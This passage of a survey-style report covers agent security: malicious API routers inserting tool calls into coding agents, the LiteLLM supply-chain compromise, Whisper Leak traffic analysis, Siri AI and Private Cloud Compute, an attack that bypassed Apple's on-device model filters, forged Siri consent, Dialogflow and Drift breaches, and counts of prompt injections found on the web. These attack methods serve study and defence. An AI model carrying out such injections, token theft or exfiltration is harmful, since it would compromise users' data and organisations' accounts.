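The paid group is also small. Even if its 28 routers were a random sample, finding one malicious router would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Some routers may also have malicious behaviour that the tests did not trigger. In the 17 cases of credential use, someone further along a chain could have copied the keys, so there were not necessarily 17 dishonest operators.

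In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) tested 20 routers offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests. However, most of these routers had English-language websites and took credit cards or PayPal, so they came from a different part of the market. The requests also contained no secrets, and the researchers never ran the tool calls. A router that tampers only in long sessions or when it sees a valuable credential could have passed.

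Wu and colleagues did find four routers that returned tool calls after the request had explicitly turned tools off. Of the 30 such calls, 24 came from one router, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the tests. The calls named a harmless placeholder tool, and the cause could have been a fault at the router or further along the chain. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. They may have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently.

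### Coding agents behind a malicious router

Liu and colleagues mostly measured what routers sent back. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) measured what coding agents did with altered responses. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls and had a test router insert them while Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode worked on three real programming tasks.

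None of the agents' built-in settings blocked any of the malicious calls. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforced this through instructions to the model, so a call inserted after the model had answered still ran. Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

Users might not have noticed anything wrong. In tests of Claude Code with four models, the malicious calls lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

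The built-in settings failed completely in the automated modes that Fu and colleagues tested. They left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions and might have stopped some of the calls. They also used only three programming tasks and ran each combination once. The results are strong evidence that these automatic checks depend on an honest router, but they do not predict how often real attacks would succeed.

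### The compromise of LiteLLM

Organisations can avoid unknown operators by running their own routers. Many use LiteLLM, an open-source program with more than 240 million downloads from the software library Docker Hub. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Fu and colleagues report that these versions stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Help Net Security, the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems.

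Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues attribute the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* instead traces it to a publishing token stolen through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner.

LiteLLM also had ordinary programming flaws. One, CVE-2026-84377, let any authenticated user make the router send its stored provider keys to a server the user chose. The developers released fixes in August. A self-hosted router is a valuable target because it often holds an organisation's keys to several model providers.

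### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even without a router, someone who can watch the connection may be able to work out what a conversation is about. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. TLS hides the words but not the size or timing of the encrypted packets. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so the size and timing of the packets depend on the text.

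In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers described an attack based on these patterns and tested it on 28 models (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). They asked each model 100 wordings of the question of whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone.

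They scored each classifier by combining its precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. In the paper's results table, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The scores were lower for Google's models, at 82% to 84%, and lowest for one of Amazon's, at 71%.

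Real surveillance would be harder because conversations on any one topic are rare. The researchers therefore estimated results for 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that surveillance would find at least 20% of the money laundering conversations without flagging any unrelated ones.

That projection goes well beyond the data. A classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.026%, or 2.6 per 10,000 conversations. If it found 20% of the target conversations, it would correctly flag an average of 0.2 for every 2.6 false alarms, a precision of about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results cautiously. They also found that more training data improved the attack, so a well-funded observer might do better.

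The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI added protection in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. OpenAI's method, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of a response. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score only slightly, from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. Another method, sending several tokens together, worked well for most of the models tested, though not for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

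The models in that study are now old, but researchers have extended this kind of analysis to agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes AgentPrint, a system that recognises which agent produced encrypted traffic. Its F1 score, which also combines precision and recall, was 0.866 out of 1. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses 60,000 conversations and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together, and examines whether an observer can infer the agents' task. Laboratory results like these may not hold on busy networks, where conditions vary and services can add protection.

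Unlike an observer of this kind, a router can change a tool call or read a password. It can also see packet sizes and timing.

### Protecting the connection

The simplest protection against a malicious router is to connect directly to the provider, but that isn't possible everywhere. The alternatives protect against different things:

| Remedy | Altered tool calls | Private data in requests | Who must adopt it |
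|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in the client | Stop some | Remains visible to the router | User or client developer |
| Signed responses | Client can reject them | Remains visible unless also encrypted | Model provider and user |
| Attested router | Operator cannot alter them | Hidden from the operator | Router operator and user |
| Credential vault | No protection | Hides credentials but not other data | Agent developer |

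Liu and colleagues tested two checks that run in the client. The first blocked commands involving unapproved websites or software packages. It stopped every attack in their basic test and blocked only 1.0% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew the rule could get around it every time, for example by using an approved website. The second check looked for unusual tool calls. It caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of the evasive ones, and it flagged 6.7% of harmless calls.

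Fu and colleagues got worse results from a similar list of approved sites and packages, which stopped only 31% to 44% of malicious calls. Their attacks were more varied, and some, such as adding faulty code to a file, involved no outside site or package. A separate model that reviewed each call stopped 39% to 64%, even when the client contacted it directly instead of through the router. Between 9% and 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewer and the attack.

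**Signed responses.** A provider could attach a cryptographic signature to each tool call, and the client could refuse any call whose signature did not match. Luo and colleagues built such a system, sign-c, which signs only the parts of a response that determine what the agent does, because honest routers often reformat the rest. The client also needs to know in advance to expect a signature, or a router could remove it unnoticed.

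In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and added about 3 milliseconds to a request. The researchers ran the signing program themselves, so the tests do not show how providers would deploy it. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed tool calls in April 2026. A signature proves only that the model produced the call, so if a malicious email causes the model to make a harmful tool call, that call will still carry a valid signature.

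**Attested routers.** In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the part of a router that handles unencrypted messages inside a trusted execution environment. Before sending anything private, the client uses attestation to check which software is running there. The router's operator can still choose accounts and charge for use, but cannot read or change the messages. Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies a similar idea to the servers that run the model.

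The system, called AEGIS, blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, without help from the model provider. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte one.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, so someone still has to inspect the code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make inspection easier. When they planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. AEGIS also leaves packet sizes and timing visible to the router's operator, who could use them for an attack like Whisper Leak. It repackages responses, which can undo some of the provider's protections against such attacks.

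**Credential vaults** keep passwords and keys out of the model's context. The agent names a connector, and a separate trusted component adds the credential to the request. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic. The agent's code used a GitHub account through the vault. The researchers checked places the code could reach and did not find the credential in any of them. All 16 security checks gave the expected result. A connector to another service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this did not expose the key.

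This was a small test by the product's maker. Kenney and colleagues also stress that a vault does not reduce what a credential allows. A malicious router would find no key in the context, but it could still read the user's documents and insert a tool call that uses the connector.

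## 2026: phones that share the work between a local and a cloud model

Routers put an outside company between an agent and its model. On a phone with its own small model, the operating system does a similar job. It determines whether a request stays on the phone or goes to a larger model in a data centre, and which messages, photos and appointments go with it. Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt voice assistant, has worked this way since its release in September 2026.

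### How Siri divides a request

At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, a presenter asked Siri to plan a World Cup watch party. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes how Siri fetched the tournament schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries playing, and found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages. Siri then drafted an invitation for a group chat, all without the presenter opening an app.

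Apple calls the software that coordinates this work the *system orchestrator*. Apple's descriptions and press reports suggest the following sequence:

1. The user speaks or types a request, and the orchestrator can add what is on the screen.
2. The orchestrator searches an index kept by Spotlight, the phone's search system. According to MacRumors, the index covers any app that integrates with it, such as Mail, Calendar and Messages.
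3. It looks through a toolbox of actions that installed apps offer and picks out those that might help.
4. A model on the phone handles the request if it can. If the request is too complex, the phone sends it to a cloud model.
5. The model chooses actions, and the apps carry them out. The system asks the user first if it considers an action risky.

*Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes a three-tier privacy design with five new models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the hardest work, including "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning", runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. The requests that have Siri do the most on the user's behalf are therefore the most likely to leave Apple's own hardware. Google also helped build the models, but Apple executives stressed in an interview reported in MacTechNews' *Federighi und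 Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* that Siri does not use the Gemini app, Google Assistant or Google Search.

Apps offer their actions through Apple's App Intents framework. If a developer adopts a *schema*, Apple's standard description of a common action such as deleting photos, Siri's model can call that action as a tool. Apple tells developers that other schemas add an app's content to the Spotlight index.

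Android's counterpart is AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16. An app declares its functions and the arguments each one takes, and an assistant with the right permission can find and run them on the phone. With both systems, the assistant doesn't have to click through an app's screens, and its actions are easier to restrict because each declared function has a known purpose. The calendar invitations that made Gemini start a Zoom call in 2025 relied on a general ability to open web addresses, which is much less specific than a declared function. But declared functions don't keep a stranger's text out of the model's context.

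### What Apple has released

iOS 27, which includes Siri AI, was scheduled for release on iPhones on September 14, 2026 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). Four days after that date, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published Klosowski's *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (2026). Klosowski found the new Siri much more powerful, but with deeper access to personal data. Turning on Siri AI merges it with Spotlight, so a user who pulls down the screen to look for an app also invokes Siri.

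An update on 26 October let Siri recall earlier conversations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). This helps users find a restaurant that Siri once recommended, but it may also open Siri to memory poisoning.

Third-party apps are joining more slowly. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, reported that a test version in July could already read information from them. Apple opened Siri AI to all developers on 4 November, but ordinary users still had to wait, according to Antipov (2026), in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*. On Apple's developer forum, someone trying a preview of tool calling on a Mac reported that 80 scripted requests produced no tool calls. The cause may have been a setting or the use of French. Apple's safeguards for actions in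 other companies' apps have therefore had little exposure to everyday use or to attackers.

Apple (2026) also withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union at launch, though Mac users there have it. The company argued that EU competition law would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to personal data.

### What changes when the model is on the phone

Apple lets other developers build its on-device model into their apps. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the research lab of RSAC, the company that runs the RSA security conference, describes a successful attack on that model. The researchers considered an app that uses the model to process emails, web pages or documents, some of them containing an attacker's text. Apple appeared to have one filter on the model's input and another on its output, and had trained the model to refuse harmful requests.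 The attack got past all three defenses in 76 of 100 trials.

In RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, each trial combined a task for the app, a passage from Wikipedia and a phrase that the filters should have blocked. The attacker tried to make the model produce the phrase. The trials therefore measured control over the model's output, and no data was stolen. RSAC suggests that an attacker could also have reached fitness records or family videos, but this would depend on what each app allowed the model to do.

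RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps vulnerable to the attack. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one, so the tenfold range comes largely from that assumption. It found no sign that criminals had used the attack.

An attacker can practise on a local model using their own phone, where no provider can notice the failed attempts and close their account. Apple limits this advantage by keeping the model's weights hidden and making every app go through the operating system. Even so, RSAC could attack the same model that potential victims used as many times as it wanted.

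RSAC reported the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple released its protections on 24 March 2026 with iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. iPhones keep the weaker protection until their owners install the update.

In return, the private data can stay on the phone, though it is then only as safe as the phone. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) counted 273 flaws that Apple fixed across its products on 14 September. One Bluetooth flaw might have let a remote attacker run code on iPhones and Macs.

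Where the model runs is only one of several choices that affect security. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences, and treats the infrastructure, the origin of the text a model receives, and the resources it can use as separate design choices. Moving a model from a data centre to a phone changes only the infrastructure.

### What Private Cloud Compute promises

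When the phone's model isn't good enough, Siri uses Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in 2024 for running models on servers without letting the servers' operators see the data. Apple set five requirements for it:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits uphold the promises, so that they don't rest on company policy |
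| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way into a running server that would expose users' data, even to repair a fault |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user without trying to compromise the system broadly |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published |

These promises depend on the software each server runs, so the phone uses attestation to check that software and sends requests only if Apple has approved it. Apple also publishes the software for inspection, so researchers would have a chance to find out if Apple approved a version that secretly stored requests.

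Attestation gives a stronger assurance than a privacy policy, but it doesn't show that the approved software is safe, so most users have to rely on other people to inspect it. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to examine code, though publishing it helps outsiders check Apple's claims.

### Apple's promises on Google's machines

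Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. The new version in Google's data centres uses trusted execution environments from Intel and NVIDIA, along with a security chip from Google.

Attacks published in late 2025 showed why physical security at the data center matters. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they observed data passing between the processor and its memory and recovered secret attestation keys. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attack affected Intel's and AMD's current server technology and also undermined NVIDIA's protection for AI chips. Two other attacks that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with older memory.

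Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are meant to stop. This is awkward for companies that rent servers, because they often buy the technology so that they can hide their data from the people who run the data center. The attacks would be much easier for a dishonest technician to use than for a remote criminal.

Apple adds other protections to these environments. It keeps a permanent, verifiable record of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who extracted a key from an Intel processor could not impersonate an approved server with that key alone. Apple also keeps the encryption keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, and frequently restarts the shared model software.

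These measures address the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, but Apple reported no tests against such an attack in its announcement. Apple also said the protections on Google's machines would reach full strength gradually over the summer of 2026.

### How choosing what to send can leak data

A secure server still receives whatever the phone sends it. Because most systems that divide work between a local and a cloud model do so to save money or time, they may largely ignore what each cloud request reveals.

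Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one such system, Hera, in which a third model with only 500 million parameters chooses between the local and cloud models at every step of a task. The researchers had the local model attempt steps from tasks the cloud model had completed, and trained the third model to call the cloud where the two disagreed. They then trained it further by rewarding it for finishing tasks with few cloud calls. Hera achieved 92.5% of the success rate of a cloud-only agent while using the cloud for 46.3% of steps.

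The training goal balances success against the number of cloud calls and has no term for privacy. A cloud model needs the current state of the task, so a single call near the end may reveal most of what the agent has read, and halving the number of calls does not necessarily halve the exposure. An observer who sees traffic leave the phone can also learn that the local model needed help, and the size and timing of encrypted messages may suggest the topic.

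PAAC, the system that replaces private details with labelled placeholders, treats privacy as part of the division. Yuan and colleagues assume a cloud provider that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. The user can edit a list of what counts as private. A task then goes through a loop:

1. The local model proposes which details to hide, and ordinary code replaces them and records each replacement on the device.
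2. The cloud model plans the next action using the placeholders.
3. Code on the device restores the real values, and the tool runs.
4. The local model reduces the result to a few findings, which go through the same masking before the cloud model receives them.
5. The loop ends when both models consider the task finished, or after ten steps.

The record of replacements can only grow, so if a malicious tool result misleads the local model halfway through a task, the details the model hid in the user's first request stay hidden.

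Yuan and colleagues compared PAAC with a cloud agent whose data passed through a simpler filter that recognises fixed kinds of private information, such as names and numbers. Both systems used Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. Two of the benchmarks simulate customer service for an airline and a shop, and GAIA contains open-ended research tasks. Leakage is the share of private details that remained in the text sent to the cloud.

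| Benchmark | PAAC's success without masking | PAAC's success, strictest masking | PAAC's leakage | Simple filter's success | Simple filter's leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 84.7% | 64.0% | 15.7% | 66.7% | 49.9% |
| Shop | 89.8% | 58.5% | 16.2% | 28.4% | 51.5% |
| GAIA | 58.3% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 15.1% |

PAAC did much better than the filter on the shop tasks and leaked far less on the airline tasks. On GAIA it leaked slightly more than the filter, though that test had only 20 tasks. Two other systems, which reworded requests or altered the private values, generally leaked more than PAAC. Altering the values protected them poorly because the cloud model could still reason with the altered values directly.

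With strict masking, however, PAAC's completion rate on shop tasks was 31 percentage points lower than without masking, and about one private detail in six still reached the cloud. That leakage might be tolerable for restaurant preferences but not for a medical diagnosis. The placeholders also reveal information that the leakage figure excludes by design. For example, a provider that sees RENT and BALANCE knows that the user is asking about money.

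Masking can also remove facts that the cloud model needs. If it hides the city the user plans to visit, the cloud model can't use its own information about the place and depends on the phone having suitable tools. The researchers ran the local model on a data-centre chip, so the main results do not measure how PAAC would perform on a phone.

Private Cloud Compute avoids this loss of accuracy by sending the real details and keeping people from reading them on the server. PAAC hides the details from the server, so they still have some protection if the server's own protections fail.

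### A private model that talks to others

The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that a private server solves only a small part of the problem. He accepts that Private Cloud Compute will probably keep Apple and Google from reading users' requests, but says the difficulty begins when an agent uses what it has read to deal with other people and companies.

Green's example is a business dinner for six. The agent first finds out when everyone is free and what they can eat. It learns from the user's messages that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan peppercorn. A private server is enough for this part, because the agent is only reading and reasoning. It must then search for a restaurant with a free table, book it and send invitations, and each of these steps passes information to someone else.

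The agent could search with a short query about location and cuisine, or it could send thirty detailed facts about the guests to a more capable outside model, which might well produce a better answer. The user's messages also reveal that Mike is having an affair. Neither the encryption nor the hardware stops the agent from including that fact, so Mike's privacy depends on the agent's judgement about what the task requires.

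Green sees three parties who might take advantage. The first is the company that answers the agent's searches, which could build a detailed profile of the user for advertising. If the same company also designs the agent, it has a commercial reason to make the queries reveal more than necessary. The second is any stranger who can get the agent to read their text, since a phone assistant combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

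The third is a government. An agent that reads everything and can send messages could also report suspected crimes, and a law might require it to. Green points to British rules on scanning encrypted messengers and to Apple's 2021 plan to check users' photos for child abuse material. In such a case, the server would run the approved software exactly as promised, but the user would object to the software Apple had approved.

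*Siri-ously Leaky*, a 2025 conference talk about an earlier version of Siri, offers some support for the general point. According to the talk's InfoconDB listing, the speaker leaked Private Cloud Compute data to ChatGPT. Private processing did little to protect the data once it had reached another company's service.

### Reported limits on Siri's internet access

Siri may communicate less than the agent in Green's example. A reader who replied to Green wrote that the orchestrator runs on the phone and that Siri's models have no access to the public internet. The reader said general knowledge comes from an index that Apple builds in advance by collecting web pages, but gave no sources and was waiting for official documentation. The claim is consistent with MacTechNews' report that Siri does not use Google Search. It could also be consistent with the World Cup demonstration, in which Siri fetched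 a schedule from the internet, if the schedule came from Apple's index.

If the account is right, Siri's cloud model could not leak data by opening an attacker's web address, the way OpenAI's agent did in ShadowLeak. The restriction would also keep the dinner query from an outside search company. Apple would still receive the query, so the user's privacy would depend on whether Apple gives searches of the index the same protection as requests to the model.

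The booking would have to go through an app on the phone. The restaurant service would receive the time, place and number of guests, and perhaps a note about Mike's allergy. The guests would receive whatever Siri put in the invitation. Apple has given its software other ways to act on outside services. For example, Apple (2026) announced that its Passwords app can automatically replace weak passwords on eligible accounts.

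### Apple's advice to app developers

Apple accepts that strangers may try to misuse these actions. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a developer talk at the June conference, calls indirect prompt injection an active research area and advises developers to reduce the risk. It broadens the third part of the lethal trifecta, outward communication, to include any action with side effects, which would cover opening a door or deleting a photo.

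The talk distinguishes two results of an attack. In *data poisoning*, the agent takes the action the user asked for, but with the wrong details, such as sending a message to the attacker instead of the user's mother. In *action poisoning*, it takes a different action.

Its example is a social app for tea drinkers with an agent that organises tea parties. The developer first lists the text that outsiders can write, including calendar invitations and friends' posts, and then lists what each action could do. Ordering tea costs money, posting to a public feed could leak private information, and deleting a photo may be permanent.

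Memory poisoning is possible even in apps that people don't usually think of as memory, such as a timer. An attacker could get the agent to put instructions in the label of a tea timer, and the agent would read them later when the user asked which timers were running.

Apple recommends fixed checks as the foundation, because developers can reason about what these checks guarantee. In an app with its own agent, a developer can add code that runs before every tool call and can block the call regardless of the model's output. The developer can also remove private details before they reach the model. Apple also suggests spotlighting, but doesn't count it as a fixed check.

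Siri has its own checks for actions in other apps. Each schema has a risk rating, and the system uses that rating and the current situation to determine whether to ask the user for approval. Deleting photos is risky in itself, while setting a timer may become risky if the conversation contains text from outside. This could reduce approval fatigue, because harmless requests go through without a prompt. However, the protection depends on how accurately Apple assesses risk, and Apple has published no error rates for its assessments.

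Some actions require the user to unlock the phone. Developers can make this rule stricter than the schema's default, but trying to weaken it causes a build error. The rule protects against someone holding a stolen phone. The speaker listed by InfoconDB had obtained sensitive data from locked devices through the older Siri, partly because checks on whether the device was locked were missing.

### When an app gives the user's consent

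A confirmation protects the user only if it comes from the user. During testing of macOS 27, the developer Guilherme Rambo found that an app could fake the user's confirmation to Siri. Ben (2026) explains in *„Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?“* that a faulty permission check let an app send Siri a request and then approve it, and Siri treated both as the user's own input. In demonstrations, Rambo obtained private photos and location data and unlocked a door connected to Apple's home system.

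The app didn't need access to the photo library because Siri already had it. The forged click in Claude for Chrome exploited the same kind of mistake, and neither attacker had to mislead the model. Rambo reported the flaw, CVE-2026-43736, on 31 July, and Apple fixed it before the public release. Rambo did not show that the attack worked on an iPhone.

With that flaw fixed, Apple's checks address part of Green's argument by making it harder for a stranger's email to delete photos or open a door without the user's knowledge. They help less against data poisoning, where the user expects a confirmation and may not notice that one detail has changed. In the dinner example, a user who asked Siri to invite five guests would probably approve the invitations without checking every address or reading the note to the restaurant.

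The checks also don't address Green's worry about companies and governments, because Apple writes both the checks and the instructions that Siri follows. Apple has committed to publishing the server software, which gives researchers some chance of noticing a change. They may find it easier to spot a new program that reports users than a slight increase in how much user data a trained model shares.

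## 2025 and 2026: agent platforms in the cloud, and attacks found in use

Siri divides its work between a phone and a data centre, but many companies run their agents entirely in the cloud. A customer service agent on a shop's website is a common example. The shopper sees only a chat window, while the agent loop, tools and credentials are on machines operated by a platform provider. An attacker who gets into those machines may reach many people without attacking anyone's phone or laptop.

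### What a cloud platform adds

An agent on a laptop usually acts through its user's own accounts. A cloud agent often has its own account, called a *service identity*, which lets it work when nobody is logged in. Its permissions can be much broader than those of the person chatting with it. Unit 42 found that the default permissions on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, were too broad. The researchers compromised one service identity and gained privileged access to data in a customer's project and to restricted source code in a Google project. Google then revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and agents, which can help companies narrow the permissions.

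A *project* in Google's cloud is a group of resources that a company manages together, such as databases, files and agents. Permissions can apply to a whole project, and agents in the same project may share the systems that run them.

Platforms also store access tokens for the outside accounts that companies connect, often for many companies at once. Many platforms let developers add their own code to an agent and run that code in a sandbox on the provider's machines. A sandbox on a laptop mainly protects the user's computer from the agent, but a cloud sandbox also has to protect agents from each other, and the companies that depend on it may have no way to inspect it.

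### One edit permission on Google's platform

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building chatbots and voice assistants. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), companies use it widely for customer support, financial services and health care. In July 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed that someone allowed to edit one Dialogflow agent could take over other agents in the same project.

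The problem was in a feature called Code Blocks, which lets developers add Python code to an agent's conversations. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that Google ran this code in one environment shared by all of a project's agents that used the feature. An attacker could use code from one agent to alter the program that ran the code for all of them. The altered program would then run whenever anyone sent a message to any of these agents.

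In tests on its own Google Cloud account, Varonis could read whole conversations and send them to an outside server. It could also make an agent display any text, such as a request to log in again. The request would appear in the chat window of a company the user already trusted, and the attacker would receive any password the user typed in reply.

Because the agents shared an environment, an employee with permission to edit only one agent could also affect others, though a company could reasonably have assumed otherwise. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block so that everything looked normal in the control panel, and Google's logs did not record the change to the shared program.

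Varonis found two further weaknesses. The Code Blocks ran with unrestricted internet access, outside the security perimeter Google offers companies, which is meant to stop data from leaving their projects. The environment also gave out access tokens for one of Google's own service identities. The tokens were of limited use because that identity had few privileges, but customers' code should not have been able to obtain them.

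The flaw was less exposed than many in this field. The Hacker News (2026) notes that an outsider could exploit it only after getting edit permission on an agent that used Code Blocks. The realistic attackers were therefore a dishonest employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Varonis knew of no attacks before then, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the logs did not capture the most important step. The logs did record edits to agents, and both companies advised customers to check these for unusual changes.

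### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It belongs to Salesloft and can connect to other services, including Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. In August 2025 attackers used Drift's stored tokens to steal data from many companies.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion had begun months earlier in Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attackers could access from March to June. They downloaded code from the account and added a guest user to it. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

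From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used these tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, not because of a flaw in its core platform.

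A Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, while Salesforce said the attack had affected a "small number of customers". Both statements could be true, because Google was counting possible victims and 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

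Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which stopped the thefts. Salesloft at first said only companies using the Salesforce connection were at risk. On 28 August Google's investigators reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

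Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. The company could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected services with their own access keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* listed what the company had not explained by early September, including how the attackers entered its GitHub account and why the tokens were stored in that cloud environment. According to the investigators' closing summary, which Clari/Salesloft published later, the attackers had used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and had stolen code and credentials from the software's settings. The summary does not explain how they first obtained the GitHub tokens.

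A similar theft in 2026 affected a company that was not a customer of the agent's maker. An employee of the web-hosting company Vercel had used a work account to sign up for AI Office Suite, a consumer product from Context.ai. In its *Security Update*, Context.ai says that an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment probably stole some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel announced the breach on 19 April 2026. Trend Micro explains that Vercel stored settings unencrypted unless they were marked as sensitive, so an attacker with internal access could read any credentials in the unmarked ones.

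### Ordinary failures of access

None of these attacks depended on a model's behaviour, so training a model to resist prompt injection would have made no difference. Dialogflow's weakness was poor isolation between agents, and Vertex AI's was excessive default permissions. The Drift and Context.ai attackers stole tokens and used them directly, without needing to send the agent a misleading message.

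The agents still added to the risk, because companies had given them access to valuable accounts. Older business software also stores tokens for connected services, and security specialists had long known that these connections were a weak point. But an agent is more useful with more accounts connected, so people have a reason to give it access that a simpler chat program would not need.

Narrower permissions limit the damage whether an attacker has stolen an agent's token or planted instructions in a document.

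### Instructions planted on the open web

Criminals have stolen data through agent platforms, but how often they mislead the agents is harder to establish. A planted instruction is only an attempt until an agent follows it, and it causes harm only if the agent can then do something damaging.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business, influence AI summaries or keep AI systems away.

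A few of the instructions were malicious, including some meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but they were much cruder than attacks researchers had published. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not estimate how common they were across the web, so the rise could represent a small number of pages. The archive also leaves out most social media.

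Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give fuller counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers then sorted them by apparent purpose:

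| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Corrupting or disrupting an AI system's work | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for an unclear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

An instruction could have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total. Of the 13 instructions aimed at data theft, nine tried to obtain a system's own instructions and four sought other secrets. Most of the 15,387 instructions came from the websites' operators rather than from outsiders posting on them. Many operators seem to have been trying to stop AI companies from copying their content.

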